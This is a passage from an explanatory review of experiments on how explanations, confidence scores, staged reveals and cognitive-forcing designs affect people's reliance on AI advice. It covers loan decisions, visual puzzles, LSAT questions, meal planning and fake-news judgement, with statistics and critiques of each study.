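Over-reliance was high even without explanations, partly because many people had made the same mistake as the model before they saw its verdict. Relative self-reliance, in the fourth row, leaves those cases out. When the verdict was wrong, people who saw only the verdict kept a correct first answer 57% of the time. This fell to 29% with the dashboard and 11% with the language model. All four groups with explanations did significantly worse on this measure than the group without, and the language-model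 group did significantly worse than the dashboard group. The small difference between the dashboard and scripted chat was not significant. Each participant saw only three wrong verdicts, so the percentages are imprecise.

Accuracy nevertheless did not fall, because the model was better at the task than the participants. Users of the scripted chat followed an average of 1 more correct verdict and 0.5 more wrong ones than people who saw only the verdict. That is a net gain of 0.5 correct decisions in ten, although the differences in accuracy between the groups were not statistically significant (p = .059). Anyone who copied the model every time would have got seven of the ten right, more than any group averaged.

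As with the mole app, whether the ch(at) helps depends on how often the AI is right. If people followed correct and wrong verdicts at the rates in the table, the scripted chat would improve their accuracy over the bare verdict only when the model was right in more than about 54% of cases. For the language-model chat, the threshold is about 67%. These thresholds are rough, but the second is barely below the model's accuracy in the experiment, which suggests that even a small drop in that accuracy could erase the chat's benefit.

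The experiment doesn't show that choosing one's own explanations caused the over-reliance. No group saw all five explanations at once, so the explanations themselves may have been persuasive, however people reached them. Participants in the chats also had to view at least two explanations per application, though they learned this only if they tried to move on too early. The results are therefore weak evidence of how many people would open an explanation if they didn't have to.

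### What people asked the language model

The 61 people in the language-model group sent 1,946 messages, about three for each loan application. Around 40% used the suggested questions. The rest were mostly similar requests for explanations, greetings, and requests for an opinion, such as whether the chatbot thought the applicant was creditworthy. He and colleagues do not list questions about how often the model was wrong, or how sure it was, among the main types, and none of the five suggested questions covered this. People could have typed such a question at any time, but it seems they did not think of it just because they were free to ask.

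The requests for the chatbot's opinion are a separate concern. The chatbot was meant to elaborate on explanations of the model's verdict. If its opinion simply repeated that verdict, a user could easily have mistaken it for an independent second opinion.

The order of the menu also seems to have influenced which explanations people opened. Over the ten applications, users of the two scripted chats opened the explanation of how one fact affects creditworthiness in general about 14 times each, compared with an average of 3.6 times in the language-model group. He and colleagues suspect this is because the scripted chats kept their options in a fixed order, while the language-model chat shuffled its suggestions for every application.

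He and colleagues also tested understanding of the model more directly. They asked participants to name the three facts that had mattered most to their decision, and compared these with the model's own ranking. Participants in the language-model group could ask whatever they liked and got fluent answers, but they did significantly worse than every other group with explanations, despite spending the most time.

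This measure predicted accuracy (r = .33), whereas people's own sense of understanding the important facts did not (r = .05). The good ratings for detailed explanations in the real-estate study are therefore weaker evidence of their value, since feeling better informed about a system seems to be a poor guide to how well people decide with its help. But people who scored higher on measured understanding also gave up correct answers more often when the model was wrong (r = −.30 with keeping them). This makes sense, because someone who weighs the facts as the model does will tend to share its mistakes. To catch an error, a user needs to know where the model's weighting fails, which none of the five explanations covered.

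### What belongs on the first screen

Letting managers choose which explanations to read helps those who already wonder how older applicants fared in the hiring data, but does little for those who don't. Offering more explanations won't help the second group if they all support the system's verdict and none give a reason to doubt it.

A warning meant for users who never open the explanation has to be on the first screen, and it should state the fault. A manager who never presses the button can still learn something from "Few applicants over 50 in the data", but almost nothing from "Potential issues". A machine learning expert in the 2021 interviews objected to having a section on issues at all, arguing that people would then complain about the dataset whether or not the system was unfair. That worry is reasonable for a vague heading, which invites suspicion but gives users no way to check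 it. It applies less to a sentence that says who is affected and by how much, since most users could then see whether the problem matters for the case in front of them.

A chat could do something similar. He et al. propose that future conversations guide users to the AI's weaknesses as well as its strengths. The loan experiment could easily have tried this by adding a sixth suggested question, "For which applicants is this model most often wrong?"

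## Puzzle answers revealed in stages, and confidence numbers shown once

None of the explanations in the loan experiment included how likely the verdict was to be wrong. Showing a probability next to the answer gives users this information directly. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with explanations and probabilities. In the first, people received the AI's help in stages.

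### Three chances at each puzzle

The first experiment used a sequential reveal with 27 master's students. They solved visual puzzles like those in intelligence tests, where a grid of shapes follows hidden rules and the solver picks the missing shape from eight options. The students earned 10 shekels for each correct answer.

The students first chose an answer alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own answer and confidence rating. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change both again. For half of the experiment, the AI was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, which explained its answer in a few lines of text. For the other half, it was DCNet, a neural network trained on such puzzles, and the explanation was a heatmap of the areas that most affected its output.

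| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

Students answered more accurately after seeing the AI's answer, but they were no more confident. The explanation then raised their confidence slightly (p = .010), with no gain in accuracy (p = .960). Each student went through all three stages on the same puzzle, so the study can separate the effect of the answer from the further effect of the explanation. If students had seen both together, the whole 12-point gain in accuracy could have looked like a benefit of the explanation.

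The average could also have stayed the same because the explanation helped when the AI was wrong and did harm when it was right. Cohen and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. When the AI was wrong, students had the right answer 33.7% of the time both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%. With only 27 students, the experiment could still have missed a moderate benefit.

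The experiment can't show whether staging helps, because no group saw everything at once. If students had got the answer and the explanation together, they might have considered the explanation more openly, because they would not yet have decided how to respond to the AI's answer, or they might have followed the AI more readily. The rise in confidence might also have come from looking at the puzzle a third time while reading the explanation, since no group got a third look without one.

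Answering first may also have changed how people used the AI's advice. Spillner and colleagues cite a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had answered first, although their own experiment found more over-reliance when people did so. In Cohen and colleagues' study, students whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they were least sure of their own, and 35.9% of the time when they were most sure. Switching more often when unsure is sensible if people are surer when they are right, but the analysis did not establish that these students were.

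### What a stated accuracy of 76% leaves out

The screen also told students that the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past. Cohen and colleagues used this figure as a rough summary of two results: DCNet solved 87.9% of a standard set of test puzzles, and Claude solved 10 of 16, or 62.5%. The figure was therefore too low for the half of the experiment that used DCNet and too high for the half that used Claude.

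Even a correct overall accuracy figure can mislead users when they disagree with the AI. Suppose the mole app is right in 80 cases out of 100, a user alone is right in 70, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in 38 cases, and the app will be right in 24 of those, or 63%. The stated 80% is higher because it also counts the cases where the user already had the right answer.

The gap seems to have been larger in the puzzle experiment. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 attempts in which the student's first answer differed from the AI's, and their percentages suggest that the AI was right in about 108 of them, or 52%. The AI's answer was still slightly more likely to be right than the student's, which could have been right in at most the other 48%. But a student who took the 76% at face value would have been far too confident about switching.

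The experiment doesn't show how the figure affected the students, because all of them saw it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites earlier studies which found that information about a system's accuracy could increase reliance on the system, while conveying uncertainty could reduce it. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites a finding that people who underestimate a system's accuracy may come to mistrust it, and the reverse. These findings concern reliance in general. Users can't tell from an overall figure which answers are wrong, so it mainly helps them decide whether to use the system at all.

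### Probabilities against explanations

In the second experiment, 100 students solved ten harder puzzles each, in five groups of 20. One group worked alone. The other four saw the AI's answer, either by itself or with a written explanation, a heatmap, or a probability for each of the eight options, all shown at once. Cohen and colleagues chose the puzzles so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four in every group.

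Students working alone got 24.6% right. The four groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among them, so the AI's answer itself again accounted for most of the gain. A student who copied the AI every time would have scored 60%.

Cohen and colleagues also measured error recovery, the share of the AI's wrong answers that students replaced with the right one. This is stricter than avoiding over-reliance, because a student can reject a wrong answer and then choose another wrong one. Each of these groups had 20 students, who faced four errors each. Students shown probabilities recovered from 37.5% of the errors (30 of 80), and students shown written explanations recovered from 16.2% (13 of 80). The differences among the four groups were not significant (p = .055).

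That result is too close to the usual threshold of .05, and the groups are too small, to conclude that the formats work equally well. Even if the difference in recovery is real, it had little effect on accuracy here. Combining the students' responses to correct and wrong answers gives 60.5% accuracy with probabilities and 57.0% with written explanations. Students shown probabilities recovered from more of the AI's errors, but they also rejected more of its correct answers, which reduced the net gain to about a third of a puzzle per student.

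The two groups also saw output from different AIs, Claude for the written explanations and DCNet for the probabilities. Cohen and colleagues picked ten puzzles for each condition to get the right mix of correct and wrong answers, and DCNet's mistakes may have been easier to spot than Claude's. The heatmap group is a fairer comparison for the probability group because its answers also came from DCNet, and those two groups' accuracy did not differ significantly.

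The probabilities contained information that students did not fully use. Cohen and colleagues calculated the results of a rule that accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top probability was more than 10 points above the second, and otherwise kept the student's answer. The rule would have got 69.5% right, compared with the students' 60.5%. The researchers set the threshold before looking at the students' performance, but they did not try the rule on new students, and there were only ten puzzles. Even so, the result is a reason to consider turning a row of numbers into a plain cue such as "Close call: check this one".

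The third experiment used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, which ask readers to analyse short arguments. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again with six right and four wrong. The 80 students were in four groups. One group saw only the answer, and the other three each saw one addition to it, which was an explanation by the language model, an explanation adapted from a commercial preparation guide, or a probability for each of the four options.

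| | Correct AI answers chosen | AI errors corrected | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles: language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Visual puzzles: probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| LSAT: answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| LSAT: language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| LSAT: expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| LSAT: probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

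The order of the formats reversed. Students shown the language model's explanations did significantly better than every other group and were the only ones to beat the AI's own score of 60%. Students shown probabilities rejected almost half of the AI's correct answers and would have done better by copying it. Even with the best format, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

Cohen and colleagues report the same test result, H(3) = 22.30 with an effect size of 0.254, for the differences in error recovery and the differences in accuracy. Two different measures would hardly ever give identical figures, so one was probably copied from the other by mistake. The result fits accuracy better, because recovery rates ranged over about 20 points in the third experiment and 21 in the second, where groups of the same size produced an H of only 7.59. The evidence that the explanations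 raised accuracy is therefore stronger than the evidence that they helped students catch errors.

### Why the task might matter

Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit the LSAT because the questions are also written. A reader can check a sentence about an argument against the argument itself. With the visual puzzles, the reader has to translate "the number of shapes increases by one" back into shapes in a grid, which takes effort and can lead to mistakes.

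The explanations also differed in content. For the visual puzzles, the researchers asked Claude to explain its best choice in three or four lines. For the LSAT, they asked ChatGPT-5 for a sentence or two on each of the four options. When the AI chose wrong, a student reading the LSAT explanations would still have a description of the right answer to compare with the AI's choice. This could explain much of the benefit, even if it made no difference whether the questions used words or pictures.

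DCNet's probabilities also differed from ChatGPT-5's. DCNet's came from its output scores and were often spread over several options. The researchers got ChatGPT-5's by asking how confident it was, and these were often very high for wrong answers, so they gave students little warning. That can't fully explain the poor LSAT result, because high numbers should also have led students to choose more of the AI's correct answers, yet students who saw the numbers chose slightly fewer of them than students who didn't.

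Cohen and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate these causes, since the task, the model, the explanations and the probabilities all changed together. Their students also came from science and engineering courses and may be more comfortable with probabilities than most people. The experiments only weakly support a rule such as "numbers for images, explanations for text". A fairer test would use one model and the same questions for every format, with probabilities that match how often the model is right.

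### What a calibrated score means

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. For example, about 80 of every 100 answers marked 80% should be right. If only 65 are right, the system is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Neither set of probabilities in Cohen and colleagues' comparisons had gone through a calibration step.

Calibration is not enough to make a confidence score useful. Suppose one version of the mole app marks all 100 of its answers 80%, and 80 are right. Another version marks 60 answers 90%, of which 54 are right, and 40 answers 65%, of which 26 are right. Both versions are calibrated and get 80 answers right. The first gives users no reason to treat any answer differently from the others. With the second, a user who would be right 75% of the time without the app can follow the 60 answers marked 90% and decide the other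 40 alone, which gives 54 + 30 = 84 correct decisions.

The best choice also depends on the user. If the user would be right on only 60% of the harder photos, following the app's 65% answers is better, even though the score looks low. Earlier studies showed people the AI's confidence and left them to judge their own, which people often do badly. Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, identify this as a weakness of those studies, whose results they call "mixed at best". They estimated each person's chance of being right from that person's decisions on similar cases, and tried three ways of using this estimate alongside the AI's score. In an experiment with 293 people, participants relied on the AI more appropriately with all three than with the AI's score alone, especially when the AI was wrong.

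### Scores that are too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied an AI's confidence scores while keeping its accuracy the same. They asked 126 people to say whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, and then made a final decision. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. In a second experiment, another 126 people did the same task after a warning about the scores and some feedback.

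| Average score shown | 60% | 70% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice adopted, no warning | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy, no warning | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Noticed that scores were too low or too high, no warning | 29% | – | 26% |
| Advice adopted, with warning and feedback | 45% | 59% | 46% |
| Gain in accuracy, with warning and feedback | 7.0 points | 12.5 points | 8.0 points |
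| Noticed that scores were too low or too high, with warning and feedback | 76% | – | 74% |

When confidence scores were ten points too high or too low, participants' accuracy fell by about 5 points, and most did not notice the error. Scores that were too high raised Li and colleagues' measure of misuse, adopting wrong advice, from 28% to 41%. Scores that were too low raised their measure of disuse, rejecting correct advice, from 73% to 83%. These can't be the shares of wrong advice adopted and correct advice rejected, because the lower figures would then mean that participants adopted 28% of wrong advice and 27% of correct advice, yet they adopted 57% overall. The direction of the changes is informative, but the accuracy figures are easier to interpret.

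A later experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI's help. Calibrated confidence scores raised accuracy by 20%, while miscalibrated scores raised it by only 2%.

Inflated confidence scores can sometimes improve decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes an earlier study in which people became more accurate when the AI appeared more confident than it should have been. Following the AI more can help when it is much better at the task than its users. In the city experiment, the AI was only slightly better than people alone, who average 65% on such photos, so there was less to gain. Inflating scores is still risky, because users would be just as persuaded if the AI became worse, and because it makes doubtful answers harder to pick out.

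### What telling users about the error changes

In their second experiment, Li and colleagues used a warning to tell participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Participants also practised on ten photos, learning whether each answer was right, and then saw the AI's overall accuracy. About three quarters of those shown miscalibrated confidence scores then recognised the problem, but their decisions barely improved.

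People shown inflated confidence scores became more cautious generally. Misuse fell from 41% to 32%, but disuse rose from 73% to 80%. Their average trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They had learned that the scores were wrong and concluded that the answers were worse too. People shown scores that were too low should have followed the AI more after the warning, because it was better than it looked, but the share of advice they adopted did not rise significantly.

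The wording may have contributed. To illustrate overconfidence, the warning described an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points. The real gap was 10 points, so someone who took the example literally would have discounted the scores too heavily. A more useful warning would state the real gap, for example "Answers marked 80% are right about 70% of the time." But a developer who knows that could display 70% instead. Li and colleagues also see better calibration as the basic remedy.

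Their experiments can't show which part of the support mattered, since people always received the warning, the feedback and the overall accuracy together. The comparison between people with and without support is also weaker than the comparisons among the three scores, because it relies on two experiments, one run later than the other.

People can learn to adjust for AI confidence scores that are too high or too low if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an animation of coloured dots, then an AI's claim about which colour had more dots, with a confidence score. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately found out. Both colours had the same number of dots, so only the score could help. Over 50 rounds, accuracy rose from 62% to 86% with standard scores, from 55% to 87% with scores that were too high, and from 62% to 88%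 with scores that were too low.

Li and Steyvers describe how participants read a score with the formula

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w · log(c / (1 − c)),

where c is the score on the screen and v is the chance of being right that the participant gives the AI. The number b is their general trust and w is how strongly they respond to the score. Someone with b = 0 and w = 1 takes every score at face value. After each round, participants adjust b and w according to how far the result differed from what they expected.

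In the group with inflated scores, b fell from 0.62 to −1.9 and w rose from roughly 0.5 to 2.8. By this formula, participants at first treated a score of 60% as about a 70% chance that the AI was right, and by the end as about a 32% chance. They had learned to distrust middling scores while still trusting very high ones, which is better than distrusting the AI in general, as people in the city experiment did.

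But in a fourth group, where high scores meant that the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants failed to learn the pattern, compared with under 15% in the other groups. The scores were also unusually informative, since someone who knew how they worked could have judged the AI correctly 97% of the time. Few real scores are that informative, and few users get immediate feedback. Someone whose app wrongly calls a mole harmless may find out months later or never, so they can't rely on practice to correct for errors in the score.

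### Numbers and words in language-model answers

A single answer from a language model can contain several claims, some more doubtful than others. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested whether it helps to show users which parts of an answer are doubtful. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, four right and four wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before choosing between two options.

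One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a single score for the whole answer, shown as a red bar. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The fourth group saw the answer with doubtful words shaded red, and could hover over a word to see its exact value. The table's figures for over-reliance and under-reliance come from the published estimates of how often people agreed with wrong and correct answers, respectively.

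| | No uncertainty shown | One score | Score per argument | Shading per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | 52% | 55% | 52% | 57% |
| Under-reliance | 17% | 23% | 18% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 66% | 62% | 65% | 65% |

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The test favoured warnings, because the AI was wrong half the time. The clearest effect of the shading was that people agreed with the AI more often overall, 73% of the time instead of 67%. The single score made people less sure of their own final answers but did not change their average confidence in the AI's answers.

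People also checked answers less when they saw the diagram. They clicked a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when no uncertainty was shown, and they searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to assess the answer without outside sources. But over-reliance did not fall, so it is at least as likely that people mistook the diagram for verification of the answer. One participant did not verify anything because the tool seemed "to summarize all key information".

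Villavicencio and colleagues left the model's scores unchanged, including high scores on wrong answers, to match current systems. The null result therefore doesn't show that accurate scores would fail. The versions also differed in how they estimated and displayed uncertainty, so the experiment compares whole designs and can't isolate the effect of more detail.

Other recent results are mixed. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 208 people, who were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high. The AI's certainty affected their confidence more than its correctness did, and the type of explanation made no difference to confidence. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer,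 and the influence of that confidence depended on the quality of the explanation. *Engaging with AI* (2025), by contrast, reports that showing confidence helped people follow correct suggestions and rely less on wrong ones.

Chatbots usually express doubt in words such as "likely" or "possible", but people disagree about what these words mean. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models give such expressions higher probabilities than people typically do, with the largest difference for "possible". If a model also chooses its words this way, it might use "possible" for something it rates at 60%, and a reader might take it to mean 40%. The models' ratings did put the expressions in the same order as people's ratings, and the two matched on "impossible" and "even chance".

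Numbers avoid this ambiguity, and they seem to be no harder for models to produce. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), a model trained to give numbers reflected its own uncertainty about as well as versions trained to use words, though the test didn't involve readers. The phrasing also matters to readers. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

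A fluent explanation can obscure either kind of signal. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared models' confidence in their answers with people's confidence in the same answers. People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. According to a summary in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), the experiments had 301 participants, and longer explanations made them more confident in the answers without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Cohen and colleagues' students reacted similarly to explanations of visual puzzles. In a statement from UC Irvine (2025), Steyvers argues that developers can narrow the gap between models' confidence and people's by training models to give explanations that let users gauge the uncertainty. Users would then see the doubt in the explanation itself and would not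 need to notice a separate number.

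## The same explanation shown at once or step by step

Confidence scores and explanations help only people who stop to consider them, and many users glance at the AI's answer and accept it. Cognitive forcing is meant to interrupt this habit. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a pause before a diagnosis makes professionals question their first impression. In an AI product, the designer can create such a pause by controlling when the advice appears.

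### Three ways to make people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, ran the best-known test of this idea with 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. Participants looked at a photo of a meal, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. They made each choice from a list of about ten ingredients.

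A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, showing how much each would reduce the carbohydrates and how similar its flavour was. It was wrong on a quarter of the questions, always because it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. Participants could in principle notice the omission by comparing the AI's list with the photo.

Two ordinary designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of them added a confidence score when the AI was unsure. Three forcing designs held the advice back:

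- On demand: the advice and explanation appeared only if participants pressed "See AI's suggestion".
- Update: participants answered first, then saw the advice and explanation and could change their answer.
- Wait: a message said for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice and explanation appeared.

The on-demand design is a form of progressive disclosure whose first layer contains no AI advice. Each participant answered two blocks of 12 scored questions, with a different design in each block. Some blocks had no AI, for comparison.

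| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Over-reliance in picking the ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Best ingredient and best replacement, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance from 64% to 48% (p = .003). Over-reliance for the complete answer, including the replacement, fell from 30% to 26%, which was not a significant drop. When the AI was wrong, people in the forcing designs did much worse than people without AI.

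Overall accuracy hardly changed, so forcing must have made participants less accurate when the AI was right. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient on those questions about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise describes the result as less reliance on both wrong and correct predictions. At these rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 79% of the time, though the averages are too imprecise to establish that threshold.

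Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences among the three forcing designs. Each had only about 44 blocks of questions, so the experiment could detect only large differences. The results also don't show how often participants used the on-demand button to open the explanation. The designs certainly differ in how long they take. In a block of 13 questions, including one for practice, the waits alone took six and a half minutes.

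### Who disliked forcing and who gained from it

According to the paper, people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The average ratings only partly support this. On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones (2.95 against 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and preference, but those differences were not significant. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when the AI was wrong. But that could happen within any single design, because a trusting person is more likely to follow bad advice, so it doesn't prove that a design has to be unpleasant to work.

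Buçinca and colleagues also measured participants' Need for Cognition, or how much a person enjoys demanding mental work, and split them into a higher and a lower half. Forcing cut over-reliance in picking the ingredient from 77% to 57% in the higher half. In the lower half, over-reliance fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. They conclude that forcing mostly benefits people who already like to think hard, and could widen the gap between the two groups.

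The evidence for that gap is weaker than it looks, because a significant result in one half and a non-significant result in the other don't establish that the halves differ. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the rate of finding the right ingredient by 21 points in the higher half and 17 points in the lower half, and both gains were significant. The higher half did gain more on complete answers (9 points against 3). They also minded forcing more, with their average trust falling from 3.89 to 3.56 while the lower half's stayed at 3.93.

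### Later tests of forcing

*Engaging with AI* compared six kinds of support in a diabetes meal-planning task, with 18 people in each group. Participants answered each of 20 questions alone, again after seeing the AI's answer, and a third time with one kind of support. Answering first did not protect them well from the AI's mistakes. On questions where the AI was wrong, participants changed 94 of their 203 correct first answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer.

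Confidence scores helped, but two more demanding kinds of support did not significantly improve accuracy. In one, people rated their own confidence and the AI's (p = .67), and in the other, the AI asked them reflective questions (p = .30). The groups were too small for either result to rule out a useful benefit. The paper also contradicts itself about whether written or visual explanations helped, so its comparison of those two is unusable.

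*AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a clearer failure, in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people low in Need for Cognition, possibly because participants couldn't check a prediction of violence against a case file as easily as they could check a photo for a missing ingredient. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem alone. Forcing interventions may have the same limit, because pausing is little help to people who have nothing to check.

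Another approach shows only part of the explanation and leaves the user to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it further. This is evidence against layered designs whose users stop after the first layer, at least in tasks where a full explanation makes an error easy to see.

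Forcing is based on the theory that people over-rely because they think too little. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports that people over-relied more when they got an explanation without a recommendation than when they got both, which doesn't fit that theory. Yet people low in Need for Cognition learned more from a programme that mainly used such explanations, so they had probably thought about the material. Some of them had still followed a faulty explanation to the wrong answer.

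### One explanation, two timings

These experiments changed when the advice arrived or how much explanation came with it. *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (Yao, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, kept the advice and the underlying explanation fixed and varied how they appeared on the screen. Seventy people each read 25 short news items, judged them true or fake, and rated their confidence. They then saw one of five screens and answered again.

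The advice came from a language model trained to classify fake news. Yao explained it with SHAP, a method that calculates how far each word pushed the model's output towards "fake" or "true". SHAP does this by averaging how much the output changes when the word joins different combinations of the other words. The values for all the words add up to the difference between the model's output for that text and a baseline output:

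output = baseline + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ,

where φᵢ is the value for word i. A word's value can therefore change from one text to the next, unlike the fixed weights in the E-meter. It describes the model and is not evidence about the news, because a word can push the model towards "fake" in a story that is true.

The five screens were:

- No AI: the news item again, with no advice.
- Prediction only: the model's verdict and a score for how strongly it favoured that verdict.
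- Static: the same, with all the highlighted words visible at once.
- Sequential: the verdict and score first, then three more highlights with each press of a button, strongest first, up to 24.
- Sequential with a boundary cue: the same as sequential, with a warning that the model "may fail on satire, ambiguous framing, or unfamiliar events" and is only one input among others.

Every participant used each screen for five items, and Yao rotated the items among the screens. Yao therefore collected 350 final answers per screen, 210 on items where the model was right and 140 on items where it was wrong. Those 140 answers covered only ten news items, and each participant saw about two of these items per screen. The switching rates in the table come from Yao's counts of first and final answers.

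| | No AI | Prediction only | Static | Sequential | Sequential with boundary cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct first answers | 74% | 75% | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Correct final answers | 73% | 71% | 70% | 73% | 72% |
| Over-reliance | – | 61% | 61% | 59% | 52% |
| Under-reliance | – | 9% | 9% | 6% | 12% |
| Switched from a correct answer to wrong advice | – | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% |
| Switched from a wrong answer to correct advice | – | 61% | 59% | 71% | 51% |
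| Rise in confidence, in points out of 100 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 5 |
| Median seconds with the advice | – | 2.6 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |

None of the screens with AI improved accuracy. The model classified 60% of the items correctly and people alone about 74%, so most participants had little to gain from its advice. One item correctly reported that the venom of a blue-ringed octopus can kill 26 adults. The model classified it as fake, and the share of participants who judged it correctly fell from 67% to 44%.

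The static highlights made almost no difference to over-reliance. Yao's statistical model allows for differences between people and between news items. It gave an odds ratio of 1.04 for agreeing with wrong advice, compared with showing the prediction alone (95% interval 0.72 to 1.50), where 1 means no difference. By contrast, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. Coloured words may persuade less than sentences because they contain no argument. Participants may also have ignored or misunderstood the highlights, which Yao did not check.

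### What the sequential reveal changed

Participants switched to wrong advice 31 times on the sequential screen and 46 times on the static screen. About six of the 15 fewer switches came from differences in participants' first answers, which they gave before seeing any advice. In the sequential condition, these answers happened to match the model's mistakes 53 times, compared with 40 in the static condition. That left 87 chances to switch to wrong advice instead of 100. At the static screen's rate, 87 chances would have produced about 40 switches instead of 46.

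The remaining difference, 36% against 46%, is large enough to matter if it is real. Yao's model gives an odds ratio of 0.71, with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27. Starting from 46%, that interval corresponds to a switching rate of about 25% to 52%, so the sequential reveal could nearly halve harmful switching or slightly increase it.

People on the sequential screen also switched to correct advice more often, which did not happen with the forcing designs in the meal experiment. The estimate for the sequential screen is even less certain, with an odds ratio of 2.04 and an interval from 0.61 to 6.80.

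The best evidence for the sequential reveal comes from comparing it with the prediction-only screen. People followed correct advice more readily than wrong advice on both screens, but the gap was wider with the reveal (the ratio of the two odds ratios was 3.39, interval 1.53 to 7.52). Yao did not plan this comparison, and it doesn't separate the effect of having highlights from the effect of staging them. Yao also used variational Bayes, which tends to produce intervals that are too narrow.

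Even a clear advantage for the sequential screen over the static one would not prove that the order of presentation caused it. The static screen highlighted every word that had a value, while the sequential screen highlighted only the 24 strongest. The sequential screen also required clicks, and people spent almost twice as long on it. Revealing all 24 words takes eight clicks, and 7.8 seconds allows about one second for each group of three, so few people can have weighed each word carefully.

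The sequential reveal raised confidence most, by 10 points, although participants' final answers were slightly less accurate than their first ones. People who become more confident without becoming more accurate could be less willing to look for further evidence, though Yao didn't test this.

### A warning on every item

Adding the boundary cue to the sequential screen seems to have reduced over-reliance from 59% to 52%. Much of this drop also comes from the first answers. Before they saw the warning, participants in the boundary-cue condition had matched the model's mistakes 40 times, compared with 53 in the condition without it. After seeing the advice, the two groups switched to wrong advice at almost the same rate (38% and 36%). Participants with the cue abandoned a wrong answer they shared with the model in five cases, compared with two cases without the cue. Yao's statistical model,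 which adjusts for first answers, shows no clear effect on agreement with wrong advice (odds ratio 0.93, interval 0.54 to 1.61).

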